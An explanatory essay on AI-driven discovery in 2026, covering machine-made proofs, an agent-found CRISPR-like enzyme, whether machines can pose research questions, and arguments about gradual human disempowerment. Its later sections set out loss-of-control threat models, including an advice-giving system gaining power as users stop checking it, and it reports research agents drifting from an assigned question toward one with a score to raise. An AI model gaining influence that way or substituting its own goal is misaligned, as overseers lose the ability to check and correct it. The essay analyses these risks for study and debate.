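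The October release was still more informative than OpenAI's previous one. When OpenAI published ten results on August 1, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. A fixed test avoids this difficulty. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* gives its attempts at all ten problems in a set from February. OpenAI thought that at least five were probably correct. It was initially confident in a sixth, but retracted that after experts examined it. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a test hosted by the research group Epoch AI, also removes most of the doubt about whether each answer is correct, because a model has to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean.

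Even without a reliable success rate, the October release showed that one model can solve well over a hundred open problems, most of them with little computing. This may matter more for obsolescence than any percentage, because a mathematician who has spent ten years on one of the 372 problems gets little comfort from the model's failure on thousands of others.

### An enzyme that resembles CRISPR

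Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so they have to find out what an enzyme does by experiment. For example, they first noticed CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, as a pattern of short DNA sequences repeated at intervals. They needed many more years to work out what it did and turn it into a tool for editing genes.

On September 23, Anthropic announced a possible relative of CRISPR. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes the molecular biology laboratory that the company set up earlier in the year, where Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them in experiments. In 21 hours, about 950 agents found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that the pattern resembled CRISPR and that nobody had described it before.

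Some biologists thought the announcement made too much of this. One wrote in a widely shared post, which the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. Biologists then have to work out what the enzyme does and how to make it do something useful, as MIT Technology Review explains. Narrowing millions of sequences down to one promising candidate saves them time, but they still have to investigate the candidate.

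Critics also objected that earlier research existed, according to MIT Technology Review. If the agents had read it, they might have taken the pattern from it. But two groups searching similar databases can also find the same pattern independently, as often happens in science.

How much credit the agents deserve also depends on how closely people guided the search. If a scientist told them to look for repeats near one particular family of enzymes, the agents might still do 21 hours of useful work, but the scientist would have made the most important choice before they started. The agents' full instructions would show whether anyone did this.

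### When is a finding the machine's own?

A finding can be the machine's own even if it relies on human ideas. Every mathematician uses other people's theorems, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa still get credit for their strategy even though other people taught them calculus. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers making a similar point about the unit distance proof. OpenAI's model used difficult human mathematics, but nobody has credited any human with the solution, and Gowers thinks nobody should.

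A better test is how much people contributed to a finding after they posed the question. If an operator who knows nothing about the subject could give the same system the same question and the published literature and probably get the same result, the result is largely the system's own. The unit distance proof passes this test, and so do most of the October results if OpenAI's description of the prompts is accurate. The Navier–Stokes result is harder to judge, because an operator without expertise might have left most of the agents on problems where they were making no progress. Quanta Magazine considers the Riemann proof unusual among recent results because it seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. Whether the enzyme finding passes depends on what Anthropic's scientists told the agents.

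The companies disagree about who should be listed as the author. Since the summer, OpenAI has signed its mathematical papers with only the company's name. Anthropic lists Claude, while Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, reserves credit and responsibility for people.

David Holmes, who helped to write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several roles: having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions about the work. Different parties can now fill these roles. In August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. A model can have an idea but cannot be embarrassed by an error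 as a person can, so a finding might be the machine's own while somebody else is answerable for it.

### A year of famous problems

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) counted how many famous open problems had been solved each year since 2015. She used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems in mathematics, with Claude's help, and noted which solutions involved a large language model. From 2015 to 2025, about three problems were solved each year, none with any stated use of AI. In 2026, 13 were solved by the end of November, and all of the solutions involved AI. Ten of these were listed on Wikipedia, and Pagel added three that were not there yet.

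The method is rough, but the increase is too large for the method alone to explain. Volunteers decide which problems appear on Wikipedia, and they may be quicker to add a solution that made the news. Pagel's category of problems solved with AI is also very broad. It includes the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Claude disproved in July with an equation short enough for a tweet, according to *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026). It also includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity that a physicist developed over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra.

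In Pagel's count, people working without AI solved no famous problems in 2026. They may still be able to, since the earlier rate was only three a year and some mathematicians who would once have worked without AI now use it. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose a contribution from AI. The count is therefore better evidence that machines have become part of this work than that people have become unnecessary to it.

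In the four cases below, machines made almost all the attempts at an answer, and in mathematics they do a growing share of the checking. People still chose the problems, and they now have more to understand.

| Case | Choosing | Attempting | Checking | Understanding | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Erdős; OpenAI's staff put it in a test | One general-purpose model | Outside mathematicians | Outside mathematicians, in a companion paper | People adapted the method to disprove another conjecture |
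| Navier–Stokes (September) | Clay Institute; OpenAI's staff, after hearing a rumour | About 10,000 agents, with staff directing them and a strategy that people had developed | Lean, with people checking the formal statement | Mathematicians had only begun when the proof appeared | No immediate practical use |
| October release | People posed the problems; OpenAI selected about 4,000 | Mostly one agent with one prompt | Lean for 42 per cent of the 372 problems; people for the rest | People, over months; experts have unpacked the zeta proof | The model, in other papers in the release; people can build on them too |
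| CRISPR-like enzyme (September) | Anthropic; its agents also propose hypotheses | About 950 agents | People, by experiment | Working out what the enzyme does is a later step | Making it do something useful comes later still |

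## Have machines only answered questions that people posed?

Erdős asked about unit distances, the Clay Institute picked the Navier–Stokes problem, and people posed the problems in OpenAI's October release. Some of these problems are old. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of new techniques in the release, includes a proof that Borsuk's conjecture, posed as a question in 1933, fails in nine dimensions. Many people find it reassuring that humans posed these problems, because if machines only answer questions, people are still needed to ask them.

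### The case that asking belongs to people

Ada Lovelace made an early version of the argument in 1843, in her notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from the instructions he gave them. He thought it a fallacy that anyone who grasps a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also doubted that people were original in a way that machines could not be, since a person's original work might be only "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

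The proofs of 2026 support Turing. OpenAI's staff did not know how to prove that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of 7/8, so they could not have told the model how. But a machine could surprise everyone with its answers without ever posing a question of its own.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, turned this idea into a division of labour in which machines answer questions and humans ask them. In *The Inevitable* (2016), he argued that good questions become more valuable as machines make answers easy to get. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, explained why machines might be bad at asking questions in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*. Wolf had been an excellent student but, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. Exams had rewarded him for answering questions whose answers the examiner already knew. He thought that developers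 were training and testing models in the same way, and would end up with "yes-men on servers". To match Copernicus, he argued, an AI would have to ask a question that seemed silly in light of nearly all its training data.

There is also a technical reason to expect machines to be better at answering questions than at asking them. Developers can reward a model for a proof that passes a checker, but they have no checker for questions. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) points out that a correct conjecture is not necessarily new, significant or likely to deepen anyone's understanding. If training mostly improves what developers can score, answering should improve faster than asking.

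### Three things a machine might choose

"Asking a question" can mean several things. A chemist who wants a solid material that could replace the liquid in a lithium battery has to choose sub-questions, such as whether swapping one element for another lets lithium move more easily. Before that, somebody chose the problem of finding such a material. Somebody also decided that the field was worth working in and what would count as success, such as a battery that charges quickly, is cheap to make or is easy to recycle.

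A machine might choose its own sub-questions but not the overall problem, or choose the problem but not the standard for judging success. Kelly's slogan could therefore be wrong about one of these choices and right about another.

### Sub-questions

Any long proof requires its author to ask questions that nobody assigned. To answer Erdős's question, OpenAI's model had to come up with one he did not ask: whether there are number systems with enough symmetry to beat his grids.

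Finding the right sub-questions can be the hardest part of research. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas (intermediate results) should say is often much harder than proving them. A machine that finds its own lemmas already does much of what Kelly reserves for people.

*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes an automated workflow that chooses and revises intermediate questions, and records how the final theorem depends on the revisions. The workflow settled a 2014 conjecture about random triangulations and a 1970 conjecture about plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Runs without the workflow solved neither problem, but they also took place under different conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

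Machines do ask sub-questions, then, and Kelly's slogan survives only if it is about something larger.

### Problems within a field

A machine can choose a problem by finding one that somebody has already stated. In 2026 a system called FAR searched thousands of papers for open problems and kept 77 results. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar search of 34,890 papers in functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces. The search found 42,483 passages that seemed to state an open problem. The project lists 126 full solutions, all of which mathematicians still have to inspect. The public program AutoMath keeps its own queue of open problems and picks which to attempt. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) reports that AutoMath found the proof this way, without anyone giving it the problem.

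These systems didn't need to be given a list of questions, but people had already written most of the questions down. Posing a new problem is more impressive, and programs have done that for decades.

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for deciding what was interesting. It reached the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, known since 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, produced conjectures about inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains that Graffiti proved nothing and only checked its conjectures against a database of graphs. Mathematicians worked on these conjectures, including Erdős, who was himself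 known for posing problems. In 2021 the Ramanujan Machine, a project at the Technion in Israel, published conjectured formulas found by matching digits, such as *e* = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

Machines have since answered some of these questions too. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that proved a conjecture Graffiti had generated in 1996. No person posed or answered that question. However, Fajtlowicz had decided that Graffiti would look for inequalities between properties of graphs, and the program could not have switched to any other kind of question.

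Language models can propose more than one kind of statement. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave each agent a paper and asked it for one new conjecture. Some agents worked unguided, while others first had to build a graph of how theorems in related papers modify and extend one another. One paper was about how relabelling finitely many positions affects Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take counters from two piles. The unguided agent made a conjecture about relabelling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent with the graph conjectured that the paper's result holds for a whole family of such games.

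A mathematician who had written 12 of the 30 papers compared the two conjectures for each of those 12, without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the guided agent's in eight cases. Three AI judges compared the conjectures for all 30 papers, preferring the guided agent's in 50 of 90 comparisons and the other agent's in 29, with 11 ties. They found the guided conjectures more significant but less plausible. The study shows that machines can get better at posing questions, but it doesn't show how close they are to mathematicians, because neither comparison included a conjecture by a person.

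Du and Chung compared agents with people more directly in Station, a simulated research community whose agents run experiments, write to one another and publish papers for other agents to read. Their original study, *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025), mostly gave the agents tasks with a numerical score. For example, the agents had to pack 32 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and they raised the record from 2.93794 to 2.93957. The agents chose their own methods for improving a score that people had picked.

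In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested AI agents without giving them a score to improve. They gave six agents the main question from each of three papers from a leading machine learning conference and the equipment to study it, but withheld the findings and internet access. They split each paper's findings into about ten parts, of which the agents recovered 62.7 per cent on average. A team of OpenAI's coding agents recovered 15.4 per cent, and another research system, AI Scientist-v2, recovered at most 20.6 per cent. Nobody told the six agents which follow-up questions to ask, so they must have asked many of the same ones as the human authors.

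The agents also asked many questions that people would not have bothered with. One of the human authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75 per cent of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details. This rater had already chosen different questions, and there was no second rater and no comparison with proposals by doctoral students. But Du and Chung saw the same weakness elsewhere. When the task was to explain how neural networks represent and forget information over time, the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, because that gave them a score to raise. Du and Chung compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

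The agents did better when a supervisor agent held them to their proposals for a minimum period and when they had to stop every so often to consider whether a human researcher would care about their work. Without these two measures, recovery on one of the tasks fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent.

In Station, people still posed the main question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left that to the machine too. The instructions took a sentence or two to set the area, which was societal problems that can be studied with open data. An agent wrote its own candidate questions, had another model criticise the best five, chose one, did the study on a laptop and wrote it up. Over five runs it produced 77 candidates (coincidentally the same as FAR's total) and five finished papers, with no research advice from anyone. Fujimura reported every run instead of choosing the best,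 but only decided to count the pilot run once three of the later results were in.

AI reviewers rated the five papers at or near the modest standard of a conference workshop, and no human experts graded them. People have done more to evaluate FARS, an unrelated system that came up with its own projects and wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in AI. According to *FARS* (2026), volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They thought a few were strong, but often found the experiments narrow or the methods weak.

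Even if each question is respectable, thousands of them might be much alike. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, starting from five related papers at a time. They placed these ideas and human papers from the same areas in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance between the AI ideas was 0.554, about 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 between the human papers. Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields without this gap. In all 12, the AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers than were later human papers that cited those papers, with an average distance of 0.322 against 0.410.

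That second comparison is slightly biased against the agents, because they were asked to build on the papers they were given, whereas a paper may cite another only for its statistics and be about something else entirely. Four of the five models were also small. But the larger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas, so a larger model does not automatically produce a wider range.

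So machines can already pose new problems. People still seem better at judging which problems are worth pursuing, at least outside mathematics, but this difference in quality may shrink as other differences have.

### The field and the standard of success

Before the five final runs, Fujimura ran 13 trials and kept changing the instructions. In the first trial, which named no field, the agent listed two candidate problems, picked a small one in probability and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. When the instructions named computer science, the agents mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, 7 of 15 candidates were about storage, compression and similar topics, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage. Fujimura then removed the field name and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates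 were about society.

Other things also changed between the runs, so these are not controlled experiments. Still, the agent seems to have had little to go on except its instructions, which included details such as the size of its disk, whereas a person with no field in mind might find a question in the view from a window or the memory of an illness in the family.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that this is true of research agents in general. They grant that agents choose their own sub-goals, but say that "the frame is still supplied by humans and remains fixed". The frame includes things like the problem domain, the benchmark and the measure of success. An agent with open-ended curiosity would invent these for itself and revise them as it learned. They consider AutoDiscovery the closest system to this. It chooses which questions to pursue by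 how much the results would change its expectations, but only within datasets that people supply.

Their position paper argues from how systems are designed and reports no experiment. It is convincing about the systems it examines, but it does not show that nobody could build a different kind. Researchers on artificial curiosity have been trying for decades to write a standard of success that needs no human judge. It is better to reward a machine for improving its predictions than for meeting surprises. A machine rewarded for surprise may keep watching a television showing random static, which never stops being surprising. Rewarding improvement avoids this because the machine cannot learn to predict the static, and it also leads the machine to move on from anything it has already mastered.

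Researchers have tried something similar in mathematics. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, a language model helps to evolve programs that score how interesting a mathematical object is. These scores lead to more discoveries in elementary number theory than rules that people wrote by hand. In a sense, the machine is choosing the standard for what is interesting, but people decided to judge that standard by whether it helped to rediscover number theory.

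Chung and Du also ran a version of Station with no research goal, and so no human standard to meet. The agents developed a culture, a division of labour and metaphysical beliefs. They also fell into what Chung and Du call "collective delusions", such as taking quirks of the software for evidence of consciousness. The agents had chosen what to think about, but they had nothing outside their conversations to correct them. These were models from 2025, and stronger ones might do better.

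The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a harder test, in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The proposal looks like an answer to Wolf, since the system would have to depart from nearly everything it had read about gravity.

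If an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 is tested on whether it can discover general relativity, the prompt determines whether the test measures asking questions or only answering them. Physicists already knew by then that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting by about 43 arcseconds per century more than they could explain. Asking the AI for a theory of gravity that removes the conflict gives it Einstein's question and leaves it only the answer to find. If it is instead asked what physicists should work on, and it picks gravity over the many other puzzles of 1911, it has chosen the problem as well. It would come closer to choosing a standard for theories to meet if it also decided, as Einstein did, that the laws of physics should take the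 same form for every observer, however they are moving.

A failure would prove less than a success, because every physicist alive in 1911 except Einstein would arguably have failed too. The people running the test also know the answer, so they would have to be careful not to hint at it or let later physics into the training data.

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Kelly's. Machines choose sub-questions well and problems passably, but people have chosen the field and set the standard of success in almost every case that has led to a useful discovery.

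### Would people keep their role?

Suppose machines only ever answer questions that people pose. The reassuring argument is that people will keep their place in research because research needs their questions. The argument holds only if asking questions takes a lot of people and people remain able to do it.

Posing questions may require very few people. Suppose 1,000 researchers in a field each spend 5 per cent of their time deciding what to work on. If machines take over the rest of their work and the number of questions stays the same, there is enough work left for 50 people. All 1,000 would still have work only if there were demand for 20 times as many questions. There might be, because people ask more when answers are easier to get, as Kelly expected. But OpenAI could assemble about 4,000 problems for its model without hiring 4,000 mathematicians, and one or two sentences from Fujimura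 set the direction of five papers.

Human scientists also get most of their questions from other people. Supervisors give topics to doctoral students, funders announce priorities, and Andrew Wiles became famous for answering a question that Fermat had left in the margin of a book some 350 years earlier. If a machine's proof doesn't count because a person posed the problem, then Wiles's proof doesn't count either. But the comparison is bad news for scientists, because if most of them spend their careers answering other people's questions, then most of their job is the kind of work that machines have learned to do.

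Humanity as a whole sets its own agenda, since people get their questions from other people, while machines get theirs from humans. That difference may matter for who controls science, but it doesn't mean that any particular scientist has work to do.

The old questions might also run out, depending on how many new ones each answer raises. If each solved problem leads to an average of one new problem worth solving, the supply never ends. If the average is one-half, 4,000 open problems will lead to another 4,000 in total (2,000, then 1,000, then 500 and so on), and then the field is finished. If it is nine-tenths, they will lead to another 36,000. Nobody knows the real figure, but there is no sign of a shortage yet. Mathematicians stated at least 890 conjectures in papers posted online between early February and mid-March 2026.

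But a question may not stay open for long. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 named open problems in papers whose authors made substantial use of AI, and 36 of those problems were posed in 2026. A mathematician who posed a good problem used to give colleagues and students years of work. If a machine solves the problem within weeks, the mathematician still gets to ask questions, but the colleagues and students lose that work.

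Asking good questions may also depend on the understanding that people get from solving problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Litt describes his research as trying to find "the most basic situation in which our understanding fails". Only someone who understands the rest of the subject can notice such a situation. The people who now ask the best questions spent years trying to solve problems, and their successors may not if machines do the solving. Those successors could still learn by working through problems that others had already solved, as students always have. But exercises teach students to recognise questions with tidy answers, and an unsolved problem may have no tidy answer or may turn out to be the wrong question.

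Machines can also influence which questions people choose to pose. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say that people select the problem before an AI scientist starts work, at least in the natural sciences (they do not dispute that machines can be autonomous in mathematics). But they worry that people select problems that suit the tool. In battery research, for example, it is easier to have a machine search for a material that conducts well than for one that factories can make and recyclers can recover. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by nearly 5 per cent. The scientists in that analysis still posed the questions, but AI may have influenced which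 ones they posed.

A better argument for a lasting human role is that skill at predicting which problems will lead to important theorems or profitable drugs doesn't settle which results matter to people. Suppose a machine with that skill could find either a cure for a rare disease that kills children or a treatment that gives millions of people slightly better sleep. It could estimate the effects of each and report what patients say they want. But which is worth more depends partly on what people care about. Caring isn't a skill at which a machine can outperform them, so a mother isn't mistaken to want her sick child to live, even if the machine picks better research topics than she does.

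This seems right, but it protects people less than they might hope. It applies less well to pure mathematics, where few outsiders care which conjecture is settled next. Saying what you care about also takes little work. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* suggests building AI systems that sort possible problems by criteria that researchers choose. People would still supply the values, but that might take them only an afternoon. The child's mother has a claim on what researchers do next, but nobody pays her for it, and it matters only if whoever runs the machines has some reason to listen to her.

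## How could people lose influence if no machine does harm?

The mother of a sick child has some influence over research because other people want things from her. A health minister wants her vote, a drug company wants her business, and her employer wants her at work instead of at her child's bedside. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such incentives would weaken if machines replaced people, even if every machine did what its owner asked.

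### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, and unintentionally because all three depend on human work and thought. For example, a government that wants a rich country has to teach its people to read, which also lets them read pamphlets against the government. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society that could do without its people.

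David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to achieve growth.

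Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them, by striking, leaving or doing the job badly. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved, yet those people's lives were terrible. The argument still holds with this correction, because people whom nobody needs have nothing to withhold.

The next claim is that people will be needed less if machines do most work better and more cheaply. An employer would then lose little when workers are ill, badly taught or angry. Duvenaud expects competition to force even those who would rather keep people to replace them. Once machines operate more safely than human surgeons, a hospital that puts a human in charge of surgery will look as irresponsible as one that lets a child operate.

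Kulveit and colleagues add that machines will pursue whatever a system already rewards, including things that are bad for people. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait, which viewers regret watching. Its makers know it is clickbait, but any who switch to long educational videos lose their audience. Giving every maker a perfectly obedient AI would not solve this, because they would still have the same reason to order more clickbait.

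Losing influence in one area can also make it harder for people to keep it in others. Suppose voters want a law that reserves certain jobs for people. Companies that have saved money by replacing staff can spend some of it lobbying against the law and advertising automation as progress. If they defeat the law, they replace more people and have more to spend the next time.

Until now, a culture has risked dying out if its customs didn't keep its people alive. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says believed in no violence and no sex. The sect no longer exists, though a crusade against it also contributed to its disappearance. Tom Davidson, who is sceptical of much of the argument, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear if nobody needed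 human labour. Machines would also be making much of the culture by then.

The links between the economy, the state and culture could just as well protect people. Voters who are rich, informed and organised can pass laws that keep them that way. These links amplify change in either direction, so the case for decline depends on the earlier claim that replacing workers reduces people's influence in the first place.

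Kulveit and colleagues think that by the end of the process, people might be unable to secure even the resources they need to survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Bales's distinction between domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the main part in determining humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment requires disenfranchisement but not domination.

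### What scientists can withhold

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, but their reasoning also applies to research. Governments and firms have needed scientists for new weapons, drugs and machines, so scientists have been able to refuse, warn the public and give advice.

One person's refusal rarely achieves much. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building an atomic bomb, and the project finished without him. Refusals by larger groups have achieved more. In 2018 thousands of Google's employees objected to a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew it.

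*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland to explain where this leverage comes from. An invention opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. Those who want to walk through often hire others to open the door, so each group depends on the other. If a machine can open the door, a general or a chief executive no longer depends on people who might refuse.

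Warnings also become less likely as teams shrink. If a government can develop a nerve agent with a machine and two operators instead of 50 chemists, only two people are in a position to tell a journalist.

Scientists could lose their role as advisers without anyone deciding to remove them. A minister might check a machine's first 20 recommendations with human experts, find them all sound, and stop checking. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power this way, as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. The paper attributes the danger to persistence rather than intelligence, and concludes that it is not enough to check at launch how much harm any single answer could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where people might not notice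 a series of small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

Scientists could lose leverage without everyone else losing it too. Scientists have sometimes used their position to protect their budgets, and research that needs fewer of them may be cheap enough for outsiders to commission. The sick child's mother and a few other parents might be able to pay for a search for a cure. They would then have influence because they could afford to rent a machine, even if nobody needed them.

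### The last tenth of the work

Before machines make experts unnecessary, they may make them more valuable than ever. An illustration with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, and a client pays $10,000 for it. Machines then learn to do 90 hours' worth of the work almost instantly for $500, but people still have to do the other 10 hours. The same experts can now complete up to ten times as many projects, but no more than that, however fast the machines become, because every project still needs 10 hours of human work.

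The human part has become the bottleneck, and it can pay very well. If clients still paid $10,000, $9,500 would be left for 10 hours of work, or $950 an hour. With so many more projects available, the price would probably fall, but even at $3,000 the experts could earn $250 an hour. Employers would compete to hire them, and students would crowd into the field.

A boom is not guaranteed. If clients wanted only five times as many projects, half of the experts' time would go unused, and if the price fell below $1,500, the experts would earn less than before. But if people want much more of what a field produces, the field could boom for years.

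Then the machines learn to do the last 10 hours of work for another $50. A client who only wants the result will not pay a person more than $50 for it, so the most an expert can charge falls from $250 an hour to $5, even though the experts are as skilled as before. They can charge more only if the client wants a human, the law requires one, or there are too few machines to meet demand.

| Stage | Human hours per project | Most projects, compared with the start | Expert's hourly pay |
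|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 1 times | $100 |
| Machines do 90 per cent | 10 | 10 times | $250, if a project sells for $3,000 |
| Machines do everything | 0 | No limit from human time | At most $5 |

This is why rising demand for experts is weak evidence that machines will not replace them later. Demand would rise whether people were going to keep the last tenth of the work forever or lose it to machines next year.

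The boom might even grow as people's share of the work shrinks, so salaries could be at their highest just before they collapse. If people do 10 per cent of the work, output can rise up to tenfold. At 5 per cent it can rise up to twentyfold, and at 1 per cent up to a hundredfold.

A more informative question is whether machines are getting better at the work that people still do. In mathematics, checking proofs could easily have become a bottleneck after OpenAI's October release, but Lean already does part of the checking. Deciding which results matter may be harder to automate, for the same reasons that good questions are hard to score.

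Experts' influence could follow the same path as their pay. While every project has to wait for them, they can stop a great deal of work by refusing to do their part. Once AI can do the last step that needs them, the work can continue even if they refuse.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have an old reason to doubt that machines could leave people with no work. Suppose a machine can produce 100 proofs or 10 reports in a day, and a person can produce one proof or one report. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to write a report, it could produce 10 proofs, while the person could produce only one. If machine time is limited, the machine's owner gains by paying the person to write a report and using the time saved to produce 10 more proofs.

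The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in reports. However good the machine becomes, there will be some task at which people's disadvantage is smallest, and some wage at which it makes sense to hire them.

Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that hiring people involves costs beyond their wages. Besides being illegal to hire, 12-year-olds are unreliable and need supervision, so employers don't want them even at a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do everything a person can do for less than the cost of that person's food.

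The report example illustrates both replies. If a day of machine time costs $20 and the machine can write a report for $2, nobody will pay a person more than $2 for a day's work on one. Comparative advantage still holds, but the person can't live on the wage. If explaining the task and checking the result costs the employer $3, the employer won't hire the person at all.

The price of machine time therefore matters a lot. If it were $2,000 a day, the same report would be worth $200. Machine time can be expensive (OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes), so people could earn a decent living as long as demand for computing exceeds supply. But companies can build data centres faster than parents can raise and educate children, so it is risky to count on this lasting.

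Comparative advantage is a better answer to the fear of unemployment than to the fear of disempowerment, because even a guaranteed job would not ensure any influence. A worker whose resignation would cost the employer $2 a day has no bargaining power.

### Owning the machines

People who cannot compete with machines might still own them. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He points out that people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances.

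Cowen also argues that people rarely exploit one another as thoroughly as they could. An individual would be almost powerless against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude against people either.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose influence without any collusion. Two shipping companies, for example, might both use AI to set prices and plan routes. One owner insists on approving every decision, while the other lets the system act immediately. The faster company would take the slower one's customers, and soon the only owners left would be those who let AI run their companies.

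These owners may not have lost anything important. Most people with a pension don't know what the companies in their fund are doing, but they still get the pension. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation permanently disempowers people only if they also lose any realistic way of getting their influence back, such as the ability to replace the system or change the rules. An owner who could take back control but chooses not to is much better off than one who would quickly go bankrupt if they tried.

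Duvenaud doubts that ownership is enough, and gives two historical examples in a passage that Wiblin quotes. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but ended up as figureheads.

Neither example fits very well. The aristocrats missed out because they owned fields instead of factories, so the lesson may just be to own the right things. Kings lost power partly through force. Charles I of England was executed after losing a civil war, which gave his successors good reason to compromise. The examples do show that people can keep their wealth and titles after losing the power that used to come with them.

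Ownership has two further weaknesses. Many people own nothing that would provide an income, and those who live on investments are more exposed than people who work. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a shareholder who loses his shares has no other income, so he depends entirely on courts and governments continuing to enforce his claims.

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need AI systems that don't really do what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. If he is right, Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to suggest that humanity as a whole could lose control to obedient machines. But a chemist who has lost her job and owns no shares would still be disempowered if a few owners ruled.

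### Votes and oil

She would still have a vote, and votes are enough to make politicians listen to pensioners. But pensioners live in countries where most other adults work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

Duvenaud also thinks mass unemployment would make democracy less stable. If people's only income came from the state, they could get richer only by campaigning for larger payments to their own group. Many would become full-time activists, and governments would want to protect themselves from the constant pressure.

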